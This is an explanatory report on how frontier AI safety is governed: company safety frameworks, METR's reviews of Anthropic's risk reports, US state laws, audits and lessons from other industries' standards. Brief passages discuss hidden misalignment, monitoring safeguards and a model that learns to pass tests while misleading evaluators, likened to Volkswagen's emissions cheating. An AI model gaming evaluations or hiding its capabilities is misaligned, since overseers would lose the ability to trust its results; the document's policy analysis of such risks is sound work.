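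The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked companies in January 2026 how they secure their agents. In February it launched an agent standards initiative that supports industry-led protocols and research into agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank or calendar service has to distinguish a customer's requests from those of the customer's agent, and check what the customer has allowed the agent to do.

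## Safety frameworks and audits for the most capable AI models, since 2023

Standards bodies have largely left the most serious risks of AI, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, to the companies that build the models. Since 2023 these companies have published their own rules, known as frontier safety frameworks. In a framework, a company names a danger, describes a test for it, sets a threshold and promises safeguards for any model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

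### From a danger to a safeguard

Anthropic's policy, now in its third version, covers the risk that a model will help someone with only basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon. If a model could significantly help such a person, the company is supposed to protect it with filters against misuse and tighter security against theft.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the model, while another had only the internet. The plans written with the model scored 63 per cent on average, about 2.5 times the others' average of 25 per cent. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk.

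On those figures the model was just inside the limit, but each average was uncertain by 13 points in either direction. If the true scores were 50 and 38, the factor would be 1.3, and if they were 76 and 12, it would be 6.3. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller models that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones.

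A safeguard can also fail after a company has put it in place. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on a 186-page document, points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The company retroactively raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk, though not above "low".

### How company policies came to look alike

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds for severe risks and explain how the company would keep its models below them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They chose their own thresholds, and the commitments included no penalty for breaking them. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published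 a framework, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped develop the idea of such frameworks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, turned this common form into a way of complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models and names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
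- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Each signatory must write a framework, report to the Commission's AI Office on each model, and normally let independent evaluators test the model. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing does not bring the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

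The code specifies which risks developers must address but doesn't set an acceptable level for them. Developers must define measurable levels of risk and justify the level they consider acceptable. The Commission can challenge that justification, which makes the code stricter than the Seoul commitments, but has no agreed threshold to judge it against.

### Moving the thresholds

Developers have changed their frameworks often. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked category of severe risk in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

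Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The third version dropped the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally, and relies more on regular risk reports in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records further changes, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons.

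Some threshold revisions are unavoidable. Anthropic can no longer learn much from the best task-based tests of automated research, because its models score close to the maximum. A threshold tied to such a test would have to change even if the company had no commercial interest in the result. But the company that sets the threshold would also have to delay a product, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it revised the threshold to fix a bad measure or to avoid the delay.

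### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to have safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template.

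| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Follow the published framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Meet a threshold set by the state | No | No | No |
| Pay for an independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

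The main advance on the Seoul commitments is that developers now have a legal duty to follow their frameworks and can be fined if they don't. The laws also set part of the framework's content, but only by listing subjects it must cover. In Illinois, for example, the framework must cover the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and how it makes sure that staff follow the framework (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, although hardly any exist for these risks.

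Suppose one developer adds safeguards when a model doubles a beginner's chance of making a weapon, while another waits until the chance is ten times higher. Both can comply with the law by publishing their thresholds and keeping to them. If the first developer releases a model that triples the chance without those safeguards, it breaks the law, but the second could legally release the same model.

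This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises to block 95 per cent of dangerous requests can be caught blocking only 90, but a promise to use "appropriate" filters is much harder to enforce. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI safety, accuses Anthropic of creating a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding requirements for models that it uses only internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the second document as necessary for flexibility in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

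The penalties are also small. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and the publicity might matter more to the company.

Congress may go further. As of 4 December 2026, it had three major proposals before it, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place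 government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A regulator that could refuse approval would still need a way to decide which models are too dangerous.

### Agreeing with a report without trusting it

In its August report, Anthropic concludes that the risk from misalignment is low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed. Claude, the company's own model, also reviewed the assessment.

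Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic withheld from the public, and did not investigate the company's systems themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented and kept its conclusions.

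Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought the company's monitoring looked weaker in the internal version's examples than in the public evidence.

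These conclusions are consistent. A reviewer can agree that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited, and still think poorly of its safeguards. That agreement stops being reassuring once models become more capable, which is happening every few months.

An earlier review had a similar result. In May, METR (2026) assessed what Anthropic's February report said about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

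### More access, more redactions

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they examine. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

METR used its wider access to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If a developer and a well-informed evaluator can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold is not precise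 enough for an audit to settle the question.

Readers could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed information that could help other developers catch up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but METR had seen much less. Deep access may not make an outside assessment much more useful to the public unless the public trusts the assessor.

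### What would an auditor check?

From 2028 the Illinois auditor must judge whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. As in other certification schemes, the developer hires the auditor. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and must also send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

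Some of this work is ordinary auditing. If a framework commits a company to testing for biological risk before every release, an auditor can compare the test date with the release date. An auditor who examined the logs might have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier sooner. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the Illinois audits are meant to confirm that companies comply with their own standards.

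The auditor has no agreed technical standard for judging whether those standards are good enough. ISO/IEC 42001 would not help, because it sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had followed its framework perfectly while its models were becoming dangerous. Like the Windows 2000 certificate, that finding would be accurate but limited.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks talk of auditing is premature. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

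Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about the risks, collecting evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work. Independent scientists could help write standards and check the evaluator's work, which would make it harder for companies to hire a lenient evaluator. METR would carry out some of these investigations, so Cotra has an interest in the proposal, but the two Anthropic reviews support her diagnosis. Both times, METR agreed with the company's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. Her remedy is harder to achieve, because the evidence most useful to scientists may also be the most useful to competitors.

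### Flexibility and fixed minimums

Developers argue that nobody knows enough to write detailed rules. Tests from 2023 would be of little use for judging the models of 2026, and a law that named them would have aged as badly as the rule that passwords must be changed every 90 days. Amodei also thinks that a careful company can raise standards across the industry, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. A company that stopped alone might hand the lead to less careful ones. He points out that Anthropic delayed a model called Mythos, and that it has strong biological safeguards because its trials gave worrying results. In September 2026, after a series of incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, although no law required it.

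Critics answer that flexibility is worth most to a company when its promises are hardest to keep. Calvin objects, among other things, that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, which people outside the company had relied on. Cotra accepts that companies should keep managing their own safety for now, and slow down when they need to. But she thinks a lasting reduction in risk will probably require shared technical standards, enforced the same way across the industry and across countries.

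The developers make a strong case about the details of tests but a weak one about whether anyone else should be able to hold them to a limit. If one company would lose out by pausing because its competitors would carry on, that is a reason for a minimum standard that binds them all. A maker of electric heaters is in the same position when its competitors can skip the safer wiring. Nobody can yet justify a number for acceptable risk, but a minimum standard could start without one. It could require developers to test a model before they use it internally, give an evaluator enough access to check the results, and let that evaluator publish its conclusions without a veto. The Illinois law requires an audit but does not explicitly require any of those three things.

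## Arguments for carrying the lessons over to AI, since 2019

A minimum standard for advanced AI would need somebody to write it and a way to make every developer follow it. Since 2019, a small number of writers have looked to older industries for lessons on both. Most want shared standards for AI, but they disagree about who should write them and how soon.

### How a voluntary standard could spread

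*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) made an early case for setting AI standards through international bodies such as ISO. Cihon, then affiliated with Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, worried that countries competing for AI companies would weaken their rules. An international standard could give countries common rules, which governments and large companies could enforce without founding a new institution.

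He sorts standards by the incentives they create. Companies follow a "network" standard because it helps them work with others, whereas an "enforced" standard limits harm to outsiders, and someone has to make companies comply with it. This distinction is close to the one between interface and quality standards. He also separates standards for products from standards for management processes.

| | Product | Management process |
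|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Container dimensions (ISO 668) | Information security (ISO/IEC 27001) |
| **Enforced** | Paper from sustainable forests | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

The shipping container is a network standard, as Cihon says, but ISO/IEC 27001 is a doubtful fit for that category. A company with poor security mostly harms the people whose data it loses, and companies often seek the certificate because a customer demands one. That makes the standard more like ISO 14001, which Cihon counts as enforced. Calling ISO/IEC 27001 a network standard understates the need for auditors.

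He points out that a voluntary standard can gain force through trade rules as well as purchasing and contracts. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. A company that must meet a strict rule at home may also lobby for the same rule abroad, as DuPont did after the United States restricted ozone-depleting chemicals.

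Cihon acknowledges that the trade agreement is a weak tool. Few disputes under it have ended successfully, and it lets governments depart from international standards for urgent reasons of safety or national security, the reasons they would probably give for AI. The European Union has since written separate standards for the AI Act, which shows how easily a large market can diverge from international standards.

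Cihon was more cautious about research. He found many precedents for standards on products and their development, but none for standards on fundamental research, which is too far from any sale for a customer to insist on safety. This was perceptive, because developers now use some of their most capable models internally, where no buyer can ask for a certificate.

His main evidence that enforced standards can work is how widely companies adopt them. ISO 14001 had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, although certifying one facility could cost over $100,000. Companies will therefore pay for a standard that mainly benefits others, at least when it improves their reputation with regulators. The number of certificates does not measure how much pollution the standard prevented.

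### Private committees as a second-best choice

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025), legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that private consensus standards are the best available way to govern AI, though not an ideal one. An ideal system would be expert, quick, cheap to enforce and accountable to voters, but these aims conflict, since accountability takes time and experts often work for the companies concerned. It is therefore more sensible to compare private standards with real governments, which have often chosen technical standards badly.

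Their example of a government failure is the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption system that would have let American law enforcement read private messages. A researcher found serious flaws in it, few people adopted it, and the government abandoned it within a few years. One of their examples of a private success is Wi-Fi. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi, which had a longer range and higher speeds, became the standard instead.

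People who chose Wi-Fi got the faster connection themselves. Competition works well for choosing such standards because the people who choose benefit from choosing well. If an AI standard protects outsiders, a developer may prefer the version that costs it least, as some companies prefer a lenient auditor. Mueller and Yoo also expect standards bodies to stay responsive because dissatisfied participants can leave for a rival body. But if AI companies are the participants most able to leave, the bodies will be most responsive to them.

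They illustrate this with W3C, which the web pioneer Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers founded after losing patience with the slow debates at an older organisation. W3C helped the web grow quickly, but it has been working on WCAG 3.0 for about ten years. Governments have had successes too, such as NIST's Advanced Encryption Standard.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, object to relying on private bodies to set standards for AI. They argue that these standards involve choices about values, such as how much risk the public should bear, and that private bodies have no authority to make those choices for everyone. Under their proposal, the government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best methods of achieving them. AI companies would have to buy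 oversight from one of these regulators.

Under this scheme, a legislature might decide that hiring software may wrongly reject qualified women at most 5 percentage points more often than qualified men. The licensed regulators would then work out how to test for the gap, and the government could withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients kept exceeding the limit.

Mueller and Yoo think people can negotiate what fairness means within a well-designed standards process. An open process helps, but the people harmed by a decision may still lose the argument, as people with cognitive disabilities largely did over WCAG 2.0.

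Hadfield and Clark have the better answer to the question of authority. But in their scheme the company still pays its regulator, so a lenient regulator would attract customers unless the government could measure the results. The government could count wrongly rejected applicants, but it has no comparable way to measure the chance that a model will help somebody make a weapon.

### Agreeing before systems diverge

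In *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), Faveri, Shank and colleagues warn that countries and companies must agree soon, before incompatible rules and systems become entrenched. They use "interoperability" to mean both that systems can exchange data and that countries' rules are consistent. Google's charitable arm paid for the study.

The telegraph is their best example. In 1865 delegates from twenty nations agreed on common standards while the networks were still expanding. European countries waited much longer to set common standards for environmental data such as maps of river basins, and nearly 30 per cent of the datasets were unusable across borders. The 2007 INSPIRE directive then required governments to rework systems they had already built.

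Faveri and colleagues conclude that late agreement takes "exponentially more effort", but their cases show only that it can be expensive. INSPIRE also shows that a detailed specification can fit some kinds of data badly. Its rules suited fixed datasets, so the Netherlands had to build a costly link between those rules and its live air quality measurements.

Their case on nanomaterials, which contain extremely small particles, can also be read in two ways. In 2011 the European Commission recommended counting a material as a nanomaterial if at least half its particles measured between 1 and 100 nanometres. Laboratories had no agreed way to check this, and different methods gave different answers for the same material.

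Suppose a powder has 600 round particles that are 50 nanometres across and 400 that are 500 nanometres across, all of the same density. Sixty per cent of the particles are small enough, so the powder qualifies as a nanomaterial. But a particle's mass grows with the cube of its width, so the small ones make up only 0.15 per cent of the weight. A laboratory that weighed the particles instead of counting them would find almost no nanomaterial.

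A project with 29 partners later compared more than 40 methods and wrote 23 standard procedures. Faveri and colleagues see this as a reason to develop definitions and measurements early. It is equally a reason not to put a definition into law before anyone can measure whether something meets it. Any law that sets a threshold for dangerous AI capabilities could have this problem.

The telegraph is an encouraging precedent for protocols such as MCP, since each network became more useful by joining the others. It is less relevant to laws, because two countries that disagree about how much bias to allow may want to keep different limits, even if a common one would be cheaper for companies.

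### What a court may do with an early standard

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported American decisions and finds that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive proof of due care, and rarely treat non-compliance as enough to prove negligence. Courts mostly treat a standard as evidence to weigh with everything else. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect that a company that adopts an AI standard hoping for protection from lawsuits will be disappointed.

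The classic case, from 1932, concerned tugboats that had no radio and so missed a storm warning. The trade did not generally require radios, but Judge Learned Hand found the owners negligent because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful equipment.

A case against Tesla over a crash involving its Autopilot system followed a similar pattern. Tesla wanted to cite an engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation to show that the driver had to pay attention at all times. The victims' lawyers tried to exclude the standard as prejudicial. The judge let Tesla use it, but in August 2025 the jury ordered the company to pay more than $240 million. That standard only classifies systems, however, so a standard for safe design might have helped Tesla more.

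Hurwitz and Lu think courts will be especially reluctant to rely on AI standards because these are appearing unusually early. Railways had many accidents before an industry association standardised couplers and brakes, and federal law required such equipment only later. Car safety followed a similar path. Hurwitz and Lu describe this general pattern as an intuition, and computer security is at least a partial exception, since the Orange Book set out classes of secure system that hardly anybody had built yet.

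Their survey is also fairly small and covers only reported cases, so it omits most disputes that companies settled quietly. The main conclusion is still plausible for AI, because a certificate for a good management system is weak evidence that a particular chatbot was safe for a particular teenager. Legislators can change this by making compliance with a standard a formal defence, as Texas has done for companies that discover their own violations.

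### Devices that change after approval

Narayanan and colleagues' workshop report, which recommended small, regular updates to security standards, also drew lessons for AI from banking, workplace safety, green buildings and medical devices. Its most useful warning comes from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration lets some low- and moderate-risk devices reach the market quickly if they are substantially equivalent to one already approved. Each new device may differ only slightly from the one before, but after many versions the latest can be very different from anything the agency tested. Specialists call this "predicate creep".

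Suppose a regulator lets an AI developer skip full testing whenever a new model scores no more than 5 per cent higher than the previous one on a test of dangerous skills. After 20 updates, the score could be 1.05^20, or about 2.65 times the original, without a full test. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that was fully tested. This comparison would still miss a new kind of risk. Narayanan and colleagues note that even small technical changes to an AI system can have effects nobody predicted.

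International rules let the largest banks choose, within a range, how much capital to hold against losses. According to the speaker on banking, they usually make the riskiest choice allowed because it is the most profitable. Narayanan and colleagues infer that companies will generally choose whichever end of a permitted range suits them. One speaker's account is weak evidence, but the incentive is clear, and it is stronger for AI developers, who can set their own risk thresholds with no prescribed range.

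The workshop also showed how a sensible rule can fail when officials apply it to AI. The US Defense Department tests expensive systems most thoroughly, such as those costing more than about $3 billion to buy. Price is a reasonable guide to a warship's importance, but a cheap AI tool that gives commanders bad advice could do great harm.

### Karnofsky's call for case studies

In *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards* (May 2023), Holden Karnofsky offered to pay people to study standards in other industries. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he had co-founded, funded the project. He hoped that companies would agree to test their models for dangerous abilities and hold back any that failed until they had added safeguards. Others could then revise and enforce the rules more strictly, and governments might eventually adopt them.

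He wanted to know, among other things:

- who should draft and revise a standard
- how costly a standard can be and still win wide adoption
- whether outsiders should check companies' claims, and how to keep those outsiders neutral
- whether voluntary standards have influenced later laws
- whether standards have prevented harm or only followed it

Karnofsky was mainly interested in standards that protect the public in high-stakes fields such as nuclear power, and in audits that require creativity, not just a checklist. He set aside standards meant mainly to make products compatible, which would rule out those for the shipping container, because the profit motive behind them would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

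His own first case study, on farm animal welfare, was based on a conversation with one expert. It suggested that the first version of a standard matters a great deal, because the people who later revise it try to keep roughly the same number of participants and so leave it about as hard to meet as before. AI has not followed this pattern so far. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework four months after the call, but in 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause.

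The animal welfare study also suggested that a company faces pressure to keep its promises even without audits, since a false claim could be fraud and a whistleblower might expose it, as happened to the defence contractor MORSECORP. This pressure is weaker when the promise is vague.

The project produced several dozen case studies. *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (Karnofsky, June 2024) lists the ones Karnofsky had permission to share, including studies of nuclear safety and of Basel III, a set of international banking rules. He found the studies informative and had hoped to publish his reflections on them, but does not appear to have done so.

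That is a pity, because answering his questions takes more than a list. Somebody would have to compare the cases to work out, for instance, whether standards with outside audits did better than those without. The studies were also fairly short. The offer normally covered up to 50 hours at $75 or more an hour, or about $3,750. That is enough time to summarise a standard's history but seldom enough to search archives or measure its effects.

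### When nobody knows how to verify safety

One reader of the call most wanted case studies from fields where people did not already know how to verify safety. The reader wrote that in some areas everyone more or less agrees on what counts as safe and it is fairly clear how to check it, whereas nobody really knows how to check a sufficiently powerful AI system. Many experts disagree even about what evidence would be enough.

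A container's strength was easy to check, because a laboratory could load the box and see whether it held. Computer security was much harder to check, and the US government tested products against the Orange Book without a reliable way to show that they were secure. This is a precedent for writing standards before people know how to verify the result, but a discouraging one, since evaluated products seemed to have as many flaws as unevaluated ones.

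Running more tests helps less than one might expect. Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without a dangerous failure. If it failed once in every 1,000 uses, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But people may use a popular model ten million times a day, and a rate just below one in 1,000 would then still mean nearly 10,000 failures daily.

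The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring the cars on the road. A model that has learned to do well in tests could mislead people in the same way, without anyone planning it. Monitoring models in real use would help, but for the most severe risks the first failure might be catastrophic.

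A member of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, answered that disagreement need not stop a committee from writing a standard. If its experts cannot agree on any way to show that a type of system is safe, the committee can write a standard with which that type cannot comply. A law that requires compliance would then keep the system off the market, although the AI Act gives companies some other routes to market.

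This puts the burden of proof in the right place, and it has a precedent. The highest-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, always need their own testing, however similar they are to older ones. Another reader, who had worked on medical robots, said that many companies avoid machine learning or leave a surgeon in control because they do not want to persuade the regulator. As a result, patients may get some useful inventions later, but companies have a strong reason to choose designs they can show to be safe.

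Requiring a committee's approval works only if the government is willing to keep a valuable product off the market. When the standards for the AI Act were late, the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. A committee that refused to approve the most profitable models in the world would face much greater pressure to give way.

### Seven years and 23 doublings

Even a committee that knew what to test might take too long. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. ISO's container committee first met in 1961 and published its dimensions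 in 1968. At the rate METR reported, task length would double about 23 times in seven years.

| Process | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 12-week vote at ISO | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 times |
| MCP, from release to shared governance | 13 | 3.6 | 12 times |
| EN 18286, from request to publication | 38 | 10.6 | 1,500 times |
| ISO container dimensions | 84 | 23.3 | 11 million times |

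The last figure is not a forecast, since it would mean tasks that take a person more than 100,000 years, and the trend will presumably slow or the measure will stop making sense long before then. But the difficulty remains even if progress slows sharply. With one doubling a year, 27 hours would become about 3,450 in seven years, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, and a test designed for a model at the start of that period would be useless for one at the end.

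Ordinary regulation is no faster. Narayanan and colleagues heard that a new American workplace safety rule can take 10 to 12 years.

Pace matters less for requirements that do not depend on what a model can do. The largest container ships grew about sixfold between the first conversions and 1972, while the length of the container stayed the same. A rule that developers must give an outside evaluator access before using a model internally would not become obsolete when the model improved, although the evaluator's tests would constantly need replacing. A slow committee could write such a rule and leave the tests to a faster group, much as Roberts and Ziosi suggest, but it would still have to agree on the rule before the models it was meant to cover were in use.

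### The standards nobody studies

Most of these arguments rest on a few well-known standards, and standards usually become well known because people adopted them. The workshop that Narayanan and colleagues describe deliberately chose sectors with well-established standards. Mueller and Yoo compare private successes such as Wi-Fi with a famous government failure, but a critic could as easily compare a government success, the Advanced Encryption Standard, with one of the many forgotten private formats.

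Suppose private committees start 800 standards and government agencies start 200, and one in ten of each is widely adopted. The success rates are the same, but there will be 80 private successes and only 20 government ones. Someone who studies only the successes may therefore conclude that private committees are better at setting standards.

Faveri and colleagues acknowledge that their four cases are mostly European and North American and may miss what happened elsewhere. They do include a failure, the formal network model that lost to the internet's protocols. Karnofsky also asked for failures, and suggested credit ratings as an example, because they had led some cautious institutions to take on too much risk. But his public list is also selective, because it contains only the studies he could share.

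Containers, information security and web accessibility are not a random sample of standards. The container is one of the most celebrated standards in history, and the other two became prominent partly because governments and large customers kept demanding them. Many other security schemes and accessibility guidelines must have disappeared without historians studying them.

A better study would start with every project that a standards body approved in a given year, including those it cancelled, and follow them for a decade or two, so that its conclusions didn't rest only on the standards that succeeded. It could compare early projects with late ones and audited standards with unaudited ones. The World Bank has already used ISO's records to measure how participation affects the time a standard takes. Researchers would also need to find out what happened after publication, which is harder.
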